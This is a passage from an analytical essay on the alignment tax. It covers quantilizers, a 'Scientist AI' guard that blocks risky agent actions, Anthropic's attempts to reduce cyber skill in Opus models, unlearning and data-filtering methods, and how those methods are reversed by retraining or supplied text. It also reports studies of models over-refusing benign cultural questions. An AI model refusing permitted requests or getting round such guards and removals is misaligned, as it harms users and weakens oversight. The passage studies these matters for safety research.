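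This loss of usefulness is small only if good plans are fairly common. Suppose instead that one proposal in a million describes a cure for a disease and the others are nearly worthless. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing the cure, while a system that maximises expected utility would choose it every time. People want very capable AI largely because it might find solutions that they would almost never think of, and a quantilizer rarely picks those.

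The guarantee also weakens over many decisions. If a system quantilizes each of ten successive steps with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. The system could instead quantilize over complete plans, but that requires a base distribution over such plans, most of them safe.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, and colleagues propose a different restriction in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They want to build a "Scientist AI" that understands the world but doesn't pursue goals in it. One part would propose explanations for what people have observed and estimate how likely each one is, and another would answer questions by weighing those explanations. A researcher could use the system to judge hypotheses or plan experiments.

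They also suggest using a Scientist AI to guard ordinary AI agents. Suppose an agent that manages a hospital's computers wants to delete some old files. The Scientist AI estimates a 3% chance that this will cause serious harm. If the hospital accepts at most 1%, the guard blocks the deletion.

One objection is that many customers want AI to do things for them, which a system that only answers questions can't do. Such a system fails Hubinger's standard of performance-competitiveness for every job that requires action. Someone could also turn it back into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. Using the system to guard a separate agent recovers much of the lost usefulness, but that agent keeps its abilities, so safety depends on how accurate the system's estimates are.

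Whether this loss is desirable depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose that giving up autonomous agents would cost the world $100 billion a year, and that a catastrophe caused by them would cost $100 trillion. Giving them up would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody has good data on that chance, so people who agree about everything agents do now can still disagree about whether the world would be better off without them.

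### Anthropic's cyber training in 2026

Anthropic has deliberately tried to weaken a specific skill in one of its Opus models. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public in April 2026, a week after restricting Mythos Preview, it disclosed that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means reducing them more than other capabilities. The announcement gave no results from the experiment.

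There is little outside evidence on Opus 4.7. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi judged it more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but similar at cyber tasks. A successful experiment could produce this pattern, but so could improvements that happened to be in other areas. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 flawed programs that manage cryptocurrency, and only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview succeeded on one of them. Any reduction in Opus 4.7's cyber skill therefore still left it ahead of other models on that task. The next model, Opus 4.8, did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests when Anthropic ran it without safeguards.

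According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and whatever cyber skill it has probably comes from general improvements. The table compares it with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, all without safeguards. OSS-Fuzz is an internal test in which models look for unknown flaws in public software and try to exploit them. The Firefox test starts from known flaws in an old version of the browser, and ExploitBench starts from known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. CyScenarioBench consists of simulated multi-stage operations. The last column shows how much of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 was closed by Opus 5.

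| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox, attempts with any progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| Firefox, attempts with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

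Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. That is close to the mix of abilities that would favour defenders, and Anthropic let ordinary users of Opus 5 search source code for flaws, which it had blocked in Fable 5. The OSS-Fuzz counts are small, and if the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The Firefox evidence is much stronger. In 250 attempts each, Opus 5 produced 131 full exploits and Mythos 5 produced 221.

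The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller difference. It gave early versions of Opus 5 three simulated networks to attack and concluded that it performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 fully took over one network in 8 of 10 attempts. On another, which no model has fully solved, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than either Mythos model, though it completed fewer steps on average. It did not solve the third, an industrial system that only Mythos Preview has solved.

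These findings are compatible with Anthropic's. The institute's networks contain common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so success may depend more on persistence and planning than on developing difficult exploits. The networks are also small and have no human defenders. Still, the institute judged that Opus 5 could attack a small, weakly secured company network once it was inside, so a model can evidently be dangerous without deliberate cyber training.

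Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 can't show that the missing training caused Opus 5's weakness at exploits, because the two models differ in more than their cyber training. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi suspects that size matters too, because larger models may have a greater advantage on the most complex tasks than on everyday ones. Mythos Preview makes the explanation even less certain, because it shows that a model can become very good at exploits without targeted training. Carlini and colleagues did not explicitly train it for its cyber skills, which they attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Yet Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, according to Epoch AI.

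Anthropic could separate these explanations by training a second Opus 5 of the same size, on the same general data and for the same length of time, but with cyber tasks replacing a small part of the later training. If the second model made 13 complete exploits on OSS-Fuzz, withholding cyber tasks could explain the whole gap on that test. If it made 4, withholding them had no measurable effect there, and size or some other difference would have to explain the gap. Comparing the two models' scores on ordinary programming would also show whether withholding cyber tasks had made Opus 5 worse at it.

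Without the twin, it isn't clear that Opus 5 lost anything. It scored higher than Opus 4.8 on every cyber test in the table, so a limit on losses from the previous model would not detect any sacrifice. Anthropic may have given up a further gain, but the size of that gain depends on how good a model it never built would have been.

The benefit may also be temporary. The blogger thezvi expects that keeping models at this size and leaving out cyber training will give defenders only a little time to use a model that is relatively better at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* page already describes a successor that matches Fable 5.1 on most work. If cyber skill mostly follows general ability, each such improvement will restore some of it unless developers find a way to remove it.

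## Whether a dangerous skill can be removed on its own

Even when people would be better off if a model lacked some skill, the case for removing it depends on how much the available methods damage other skills. In the factory example, removing the ability to find software flaws improved the outcome by $10 million. If the same training also ruined $12 million worth of ordinary debugging help, the developer would have done better to leave the skill alone.

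### What unlearning does to neighbouring subjects

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing that knowledge from models. The published version of the test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote questions that come close to dangerous knowledge but leave out the most sensitive details. A model with a low score probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need, but a high score doesn't show that a model could help build a weapon.

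The removal method is RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. It trains the model to minimise a loss with two parts:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖² over tokens t of hazardous text

L_retain = average of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖² over tokens t of harmless text

M(t) is the model's internal activity at one chosen layer when it reads token t. M_old is a frozen copy of the original model, and M_new is the model in training. The vector u is a fixed random direction of length 1, and c sets how far to push along it. The forget term moves the activity for hazardous text towards a meaningless point that later layers can't use. The retain term keeps the activity for harmless text where it was, and α sets the weight of this term. Gradient projection has the opposite aim, since it protects chosen directions from training.

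The table shows the effect on Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. Every question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Test | Before | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 | 25.9 |
| MMLU, computer security | 65 | 45 |

A developer who tolerated a 1-point loss on MMLU would accept this model, even though it had lost all measurable knowledge of introductory virology and half of its above-chance score in computer security. These were the subjects closest to the target. If all 57 subjects count equally, those two account for about 0.8 of the 1.0-point fall, so the other 55 hardly changed on average. Scores in college biology and college computer science held up well.

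An earlier version of the method did more damage to a larger model, Yi-34B. The model's computer security score fell from 84 to 46 and its college computer science score from 67 to 52, while its overall MMLU score fell by only 3.9 points.

The choice of harmless text helps explain this pattern. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia articles, so the retain term did little to protect virology or computer security. They had also collected harmless biology and programming texts, but found that RMU worked better when the harmless text was very different from the hazardous text. Similar text tended to reteach the model what it was supposed to forget, so protecting related knowledge can make the hazardous knowledge harder to remove.

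They also used RMU to remove ordinary school and university subjects from Zephyr-7B, and checked a related subject each time.

| Subject removed | Its score | Related subject | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 |
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 |

Econometrics scores lost about a fifth of their margin above guessing, mathematics scores more than half, and jurisprudence scores about three quarters. The method was therefore fairly selective for one pair of subjects but hardly at all for another.

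Unlearning research has since produced many new methods, but its tests have changed less. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) combines erasing knowledge with refusing questions about it, and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) examines whether unlearning needs repeated tuning. Both still use Zephyr-7B and describe the WMDP test as a comparison between accuracy on WMDP questions and accuracy on MMLU. A method could do well on that comparison and still erase the model's knowledge of virology.

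RMU's effects are also easy to reverse. Li and colleagues found that further training restored the model's cybersecurity score, and they recommended RMU mainly for models that a company hosts itself.

### Leaving the skill out of the training data

A developer can instead try to stop a model from learning the skill. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to biological threats. They had a language model list the key terms in 24,453 biology documents collected for WMDP. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a final stage of higher-quality text. In the final stage, a weaker filter used a small classifier to keep flagged documents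 that it judged harmless, and removed only 4.96%.

The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP biology questions when O'Brien and colleagues scored each answer separately. When the prompt included all the options, the models did somewhat better, though still worse than an unfiltered model. The researchers found no loss in common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension or the 53 MMLU subjects they counted as outside biology.

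*Deep Ignorance* tested high-school and college biology separately from other subjects, but left virology and medical genetics out of both groups because they overlap with WMDP. RMU did some of its worst damage in virology, so the general scores can't show whether filtering was any more selective there. There is reason to doubt that it was. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

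Filtering removed hazardous knowledge much more durably than unlearning does. The filtered models resisted relearning it during up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the post-training methods that O'Brien and colleagues compared could withstand. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity much as RMU does, but it left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged.

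Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05% of these models' pretraining data, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge is a small amount. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power, since WMDP and its datasets cost over $200,000 to make. Nobody has measured how much the difficulty of obtaining that text would slow down a determined group.

They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities. To answer a technical question about a pathogen, a model needs particular facts that appear in a small share of documents, but it can write an insult using words that appear throughout its training data. This would explain why other researchers found that removing toxic text from pretraining sometimes made models easier to manipulate after safety training.

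### Filtering words instead of documents

Dropping whole documents from the training data also discards harmless text, since an article about water-efficient farming may contain just one sentence about salmonella. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested filtering individual tokens, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters trained on educational web text. Models this small know too little to be dangerous, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

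The researchers used a classifier to mark the medical tokens and tested two ways of handling them. In loss masking, the tokens stay in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original.

At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7000 of the computing power. A model trained with document filtering matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology but had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. Among models with 521 million parameters, token filtering preserved more biology ability than document filtering for the same loss of medical ability.

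Filtering also affected how well the models learned to refuse. After training on examples of refusing medical questions, the token-filtered model refused such questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. However, token-filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer who removed all of medicine could teach a model to refuse medical questions but would struggle to make it refuse only those about infectious disease.

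Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduced medical knowledge more in larger models. But larger models also needed less further training, as a share of their pretraining, to relearn it to the level of an unfiltered model. This share fell faster with RMU than with filtering, so filtering's advantage over RMU grew with model size.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, make relearning harder by suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining as well as filtering it out. They alternate ordinary training on the filtered text with steps that make the model worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, to match an unfiltered model, their model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression harmed the knowledge they wanted to keep more, though the trade-off improved as models grew.

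### Confining a skill to chosen parameters

Filtering relies on finding nearly all of the relevant text, and some always slips through. To get around this, *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposed steering a skill into a chosen part of the model during training, then deleting that part. Shilov and colleagues developed an improved version, selective gradient masking (SGTM).

The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7% of the text. In each block of layers, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other internal units for biology. Text labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters. They switched these parameters off for a tenth of the remaining text, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them, and trained the whole model as usual on the other nine tenths.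 After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

Unlabelled biology text also tends to change the reserved parameters most, because the knowledge it draws on is already there. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the skill to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model.

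In the Wikipedia experiment, SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either of two document filters at any given level of general knowledge. One filter dropped only biology articles, and the stricter one also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. On those three subjects, the SGTM model scored between the two filtered models. Even the filter that dropped only biology articles made the model worse at these subjects than no filtering did. Some of a model's knowledge of medicine evidently comes from reading about biology, so even perfect labels wouldn't make removal perfectly selective.

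Two of these studies compared how much text a model needs to relearn the skill. For each study, the table shows the amounts relative to RMU, which is set to 1.

| Method | Medicine, 1.8 billion parameters (Rathi and Radford) | Biology, 254 million parameters (Shilov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | 1 |
| Filtering documents | 1.5 | 6.5 to 7 |
| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 | not tested |
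| Token filtering, removal | 13 | not tested |
| SGTM | not tested | 7 |

Document filtering did much worse in the first study than in the second. This may be because a Wikipedia article usually keeps to one subject, while web pages mix medicine with other subjects. That explanation is more plausible than a difference in model size, since filtering's advantage over RMU should grow with size. If it is right, document filtering on real pretraining data would leave more medical content behind than the Wikipedia result suggests.

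### Costs and timing

The methods differ in how much they cost and in how early a developer has to commit to them.

| Method | When the developer must choose | Extra computing | If the choice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | After training | Very little | Go back to the saved original |
| Filtering | Before pretraining | Under 1% in *Deep Ignorance* | Teach lost material later, or retrain if too much got through |
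| SGTM | The subject before pretraining, its deletion afterwards | 5 to 6% | Keep the reserved parameters, or retrain if too much leaked |

For a hypothetical $100 million training run, filtering would add less than $1 million and SGTM $5 million to $6 million. Missing a lot of dangerous text could cost far more, since the developer would have to retrain on a corrected dataset, as Siddiqui and colleagues point out. Unlearning could be a cheaper repair, but it is easier to undo. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering combined with circuit breaking resisted attacks better overall than either did alone.

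Removing too much is easier to fix. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could train the missing material back into a filtered model and offer that version to trusted users. They think this would be fairly cheap for the developer but expensive for an attacker. Both would need similar training, however, so the developer's advantage has to come from better data and a larger budget, and it would be small against a well-funded attacker.

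One SGTM training run produces versions of a model with and without the dangerous skill. The model has the skill until the developer deletes the reserved parameters, so a company could give the full version to verified users and the reduced one to everyone else. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) counts this as an advantage over filtering. For a model that anyone can download, the developer would publish only the reduced version.

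The most durable methods remove a skill before pretraining, so the developer also has to predict which skills will be dangerous when the model comes out, perhaps a year later. With RMU, the developer can test the finished model before deciding what to remove. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that experiments with pretraining data are expensive, error-prone and slow to give results.

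### Can reasoning rebuild what was removed?

These methods all target what a model learns from particular text. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a model that reasons well might work out some of that knowledge again from what remains.

How likely this is should depend on the skill. The result of a laboratory experiment is hard to deduce without running the experiment, so a model that never read the result may not know it. But the way a program fails follows from its code, which the model can read, so anyone who understands programming very well is already some way towards finding security flaws. Removal should therefore last longer for facts about pathogens than for skill at hacking. Opus 5 scored high on cyber tests without deliberate cyber training, which also suggests that general ability carries over to hacking.

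Li and colleagues similarly considered biology a better candidate for unlearning than cybersecurity, because some biology knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, is mainly useful for attack, while most cybersecurity knowledge is useful for both attack and defence. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to general capabilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security and whether dangerous skills can emerge from harmless data.

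*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that hazardous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so removing one damages the other. Its method instead puts a special marker before hazardous sentences during continued pretraining, and aims to teach the model to refuse without losing expertise. This could preserve knowledge of related subjects, but the hazardous knowledge stays in the model, which matters most if anyone can download the weights.

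A model can also learn a subject from small traces of it. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from the occasional French phrases in them. They suggest that filtering may become more effective as models get larger, then less effective once models are capable enough to learn from the few examples that the filter missed or a search tool supplied. They argue that filtering would still help then, because a model that has to reason through an unfamiliar subject would give a safety classifier more text to examine. This benefit depends on the model writing out its reasoning.

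O'Brien and colleagues tested a simpler way around filtering, which was to give their filtered models biology questions together with a passage that contained the answer. The models did well, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them. A model with a search tool could therefore regain some of the lost skill from public sources, though they note that a person could search those sources without the model. Unlike filtering, circuit breaking blocked this use of supplied text. None of their defences, alone or combined, held up when an attacker could both retrain the model and supply the information.

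We can learn little from these experiments about strong reasoning, because none of the models had it. The largest model trained on filtered text had 6.9 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, and it was tested on single questions. A better test would start with two capable models, identical except that one had been trained without any text about the target subject. Researchers would give both the same reasoning training in mathematics and programming, with nothing from that subject, and test them on the subject before and after. Suppose the unfiltered model's score rose from 60 to 70 and the filtered model's from 30 to 60. The gap would have shrunk from 30 points to 10, so reasoning would have restored most of what filtering removed. If both scores rose by 10 instead, the gap would still be 30 points, and reasoning would have been unable to supply the missing knowledge.

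## How to decide which skills deserve protection

To limit the alignment tax, a developer needs a protected set, which is a list of skills the model should keep. Few papers explain how these skills were chosen, and most take them from the same handful of popular benchmarks.

### The default list

Suppose a developer measures general performance as a weighted average:

Perf_G = Σ wᵢ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score on skill i, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. If the other scores stay the same, a tolerance of ε lets skill i fall by ε/wᵢ points. With a tolerance of 1 point, a skill that makes up a fifth of the average can fall by 5 points, and one that makes up a fiftieth can fall by 50. A skill that isn't on the list has a weight of zero, so it can disappear. Choosing the weights therefore means deciding how much each skill matters, and weighting every benchmark equally is also a value judgement.

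Seven recent papers on safety and preference training give a fair picture of which skills are usually tested. All seven test exam knowledge with MMLU or a harder version of it, six test whether a model follows instructions, four test mathematics, and two test code. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) uses MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) adds school science and short programs, and labels the average of its five tests "General". *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) and *ShallowDefend* (2026) include common sense, and *ReSI* (2026) includes graduate-level science. The other two papers are on the projection methods OGPSA and NSPO. None of the seven papers tests fiction, the variety of a model's answers, or languages with little training text.

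Computers can score popular benchmarks, and because other papers report them, readers can compare methods. Models that do well on one general benchmark also tend to do well on others, so a few benchmarks might stand in for many, though this correlation is weak evidence of what training does to any one model. Popular benchmarks can also become less informative over time. *EvalSafetyGap* cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning the leading models' scores were too close together to distinguish the models well.

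The protected data can also resemble the tests. Niu and colleagues protected 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code, and took the mathematics examples from GSM8K, which they also used as a test. Good scores on such tests are weak evidence that a method preserves skills unlike those in the sample, since Sun and colleagues found that the choice of reference data changed which skills survived.

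Even a listed skill may get little protection if the tests don't match how people use the model. *ShallowDefend* ran its general tests as plain text completion, without the chat format people normally use. The paper acknowledges that this bypasses the part of safety training tied to that format. The model's steady scores suggest that its knowledge survived, but people using it as a chatbot could still get worse answers.

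Gaps in the list of protected skills matter more when the search for training methods is automated. Chen and colleagues had AI agents invent methods to fix ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery, and disqualified any method that clearly lowered one of the three general scores. For each failure, the agents' best result came from roughly 150 scored methods. The paper doesn't show that the best methods weakened other skills, but the general tests would not have ruled out a method that made a model safer but much worse at Swahili.

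### A language can fall while English rises

Safety training did almost exactly that in another experiment. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-3-8B on safety data in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested it on MMLU questions in 15 languages.

| Language | Before | Safety fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.36 | 75.79 | 74.43 |
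| Chinese | 58.27 | 68.98 | 59.08 |
| Bengali | 63.27 | 49.91 | 63.52 |
| Swahili | 42.72 | 28.76 | 43.11 |
| Average of all 15 | 64.65 | 59.22 | 65.15 |

A developer who tested only English would have seen a small gain from fine-tuning, but in Swahili the model lost nearly four fifths of its margin above guessing. This loss brought no gain in safety on one of the paper's two safety tests, where attacks in Swahili succeeded 95% of the time before fine-tuning and 96% afterwards. The model's Bengali score fell by 13 points even though the training data included Bengali.

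DPO caused almost no loss in any of these languages, though it also reduced successful attacks less on average. So safety training didn't have to cause this damage, and a developer who had tested Swahili could have noticed it and tried another method.

### Knowledge that a model won't express

Some losses that the usual tests don't cover are losses of willingness to answer. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026; earlier titled *The Alignment Veto*) tested 26 models on 864 questions from two large opinion surveys covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. It classed 29 questions as sensitive, on topics such as religious tolerance and domestic violence, and 47 as benign. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones.

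To find out whether a refusing model knew the answer, the researchers looked at the scores it gave to each possible first word of its reply. They kept only the words that matched a survey option, rescaled those scores into probabilities and took the average answer. They then calculated

accuracy = 1 − |model's average − survey average| / length of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 4, for example, a model average of 2.1 and a survey average of 1.5 would give an accuracy of 0.8. The models' internal answers had an accuracy of 0.718 on sensitive questions they refused and 0.690 on sensitive questions they answered freely. In one case, 84% of the people surveyed said "no", and a refusing model's internal scores put 88% on "no", although the model said "yes" when it did answer.

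The paper calls this pattern an alignment veto, meaning that the model represents public opinion fairly accurately but safety training blocks it from giving that information. Other experiments support this reading. Strengthening or weakening the direction in a model's internal activity linked to refusal moved the refusal rate between 0% and 100%. Asking how an average person from a country would respond also lowered refusals and raised accuracy.

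The gap between 0.718 and 0.690 is small, and it compares different sets of refused and answered questions. Relabeling the options changes the scores for single questions, so the example of 84% and 88% is only an illustration. The gap in average accuracy also disappeared on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions. A veto explains only some failures. By the paper's count, 11 of the 29 sensitive questions fit it, while on 9 others, mostly about gender equality, models answered readily and got public opinion wrong. Changing how readily a model refuses would help with the 11 but not with those 9.

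### What averages hide

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after some stage of training, on about 100 smaller tests. They counted a question as forgotten if a model got it right before and wrong after. If a model loses 15 right answers on a 100-question test but gets 15 others right that it used to get wrong, its score stays the same, but someone who relied on the 15 forgotten answers has lost them.

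Lucky guesses also create such switches, so the researchers subtract the number they would expect from chance. With k options and accuracies a₁ before and a₂ after, the expected share is

(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

For four options and 80% accuracy both times, this is about 1.3%, so roughly 13.7 of the 15 forgotten answers remain after the correction.

The table shows what happened when instruction tuning turned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B into a chat model.

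| Group of tests | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| Mathematics | 7.3% | 19.3% |

Mathematics improved a great deal, while culture and knowledge got worse. Forgetting across the study was mostly low to moderate and tended to be lower in larger models. Culture and knowledge were the recurring exceptions, even in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which lost about 15% of each.

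These labels are broader than the tests behind them. "Culture" consists of two tasks, judging whether sentences about sport are plausible and recommending films, and "knowledge" includes counting objects. The researchers also prompted the pretrained and tuned models differently, and they caution that a forgotten answer may still be in the model. The training wasn't mainly about safety. The study is therefore good evidence that post-training changes different skills in different directions, but it gives little support to the claim that safety training erases culture.

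### Variety, other points of view and confidence

Output diversity is harder to put on a list of protected skills, because losing some of it can be an improvement. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, collected 16 answers to each prompt from versions of Olmo 3 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The finished reasoning model kept 38% of the pretrained model's diversity, and the finished instruction model 34%. On mathematics and coding tasks, some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers.

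The effective number of different stories among the 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Yet the judge, another language model, preferred the trained models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. A person who wants one good story gains from this training, while a publisher that receives thousands of stories from the same model may find them all alike. A quality benchmark would show the gain but not the loss of variety. Using larger models may not solve this, since *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that diversity rose with size in pretrained Qwen and Llama models but fell with size after post-training.

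Post-training can also make a model worse at expressing views other than its default ones. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models towards one side of everyday value disagreements, such as individual choice against the needs of the group. The models soon gave the trained side's answer almost every time, as intended, but they also became worse at giving the other side's answer when a prompt explicitly asked for it. Mostly they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view, and outright refusal explained only a small share of the failures. Further training on recognising each side restored much of the ability with little change to the models' default answers. Deployed models get far more varied training, so the experiment shows that this loss can happen but not how large it is in practice.

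A model's calibration can also get worse while its accuracy holds steady. If a model is right 80% of the time and post-training raises its typical confidence from 80% to 99%, its MMLU score doesn't change. But a nurse who double-checks only the answers below 90% confidence would go from checking all of them to checking none. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) described such a loss. On part of MMLU, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after. GPT-4 is now old, and the size of the loss may be different in current models. Chen and colleagues treat a related skill as part of safety, counting overconfident answers among their ten alignment failures.

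### Six criteria

Developers need reasons to protect one skill ahead of another, because each addition to the protected set can leave less room for safety training. Niu and colleagues found this when they enlarged their sample.

Benefit is the starting point, since a skill that helps nobody isn't worth any extra harm. Who benefits matters as well as the total. Suppose an update can preserve either slightly better prose for 10 million English speakers, worth $1 a year to each, or the only usable assistant for 40,000 speakers of a small language, worth $200 a year to each. Someone who simply adds up benefits would protect the prose, which is worth $10 million a year against $8 million for the assistant, but someone who gives extra weight to large losses for a few people would protect the assistant.

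The more severe the harm someone could do by misusing a skill, the weaker the case for protecting it. Severity deserves separate attention from average harm because some harms are permanent. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, the developer can't undo the damage the way it could refund a customer for a bad translation.

When people can get the same help elsewhere, they lose less if a model loses a skill. But removing the skill also prevents less misuse, because attackers can use the substitute too. Protecting a skill is therefore most valuable when legitimate users have no alternative and attackers have several.

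Some skills support many others. If a model gets worse at reading long documents, it also gets worse at law, history and customer service, so a developer should count those losses too. Such a skill can deserve protection even if nobody asks for it specifically.

A developer can be less cautious about losing a skill if the loss is easy to reverse. It can usually go back to an old copy of the model, but then it gives up the new safety training. The loss is easy to reverse only if the developer can restore the skill and keep the safety, as Dierking and colleagues largely did.

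The last consideration is whether the tests represent the people who would be harmed by losing the skill. If they don't, an accidental loss is more likely to go unnoticed, though the skill itself is no more valuable. Programmers would notice a fall in coding ability within hours, and several benchmarks would confirm it. Speakers of a language that no benchmark covers would have to discover the damage themselves and then persuade the developer that it is real.

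### Four hard cases

The entries below are judgements, and people who know these fields could dispute several of them.

| | Pathogen biology | Persuasion | Convincing villains | A language with few speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Patients and researchers | Teachers, charities, sellers | Writers and audiences | Its speakers |
| Worst misuse | Mass death | Fraud and manipulation on a large scale | Harmful requests disguised as fiction | Attacks that safeguards miss |
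| Substitutes for legitimate users | Good for experts | Good | Good | Poor |
| Skills that depend on it | Much of medicine | Teaching, negotiation | Debate practice, spotting scams | Every other skill, for people who speak only that language |
| Restoring a lost skill | Possible with suitable data | Fairly easy | Fairly easy | Hard, because text is scarce |
| Covered by the usual tests | Partly | No | No | No |

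In pathogen biology, almost every consideration except the severity of misuse favors protection. The benefits are large and medicine depends on the subject, but the worst outcome is so bad that even a small chance of it matters. If a developer can separate the dangerous parts, it can protect knowledge of how infections spread and how vaccines work, but not practical guidance on making a pathogen deadlier. If it can't, because unlearning would also damage ordinary virology, a company that hosts its model can keep the whole subject and screen requests. A company that publishes the weights can't undo a decision to keep the dangerous skill, so it has more reason to remove it and accept the damage to virology.

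Persuasion is harder to divide by subject. An honest appeal for blood donors and a dishonest appeal for money both depend on understanding what moves a reader. The difference is whether the claims are true and whether the writer is hiding something, and that is mostly a matter of propensity. A developer therefore has good reason to protect the ability to argue well while training the model not to deceive. But if a benchmark rewards a model for every mind it changes, protecting that score also protects manipulation. A better test would have the model make the strongest case for each side of a question and would deduct points for false claims.

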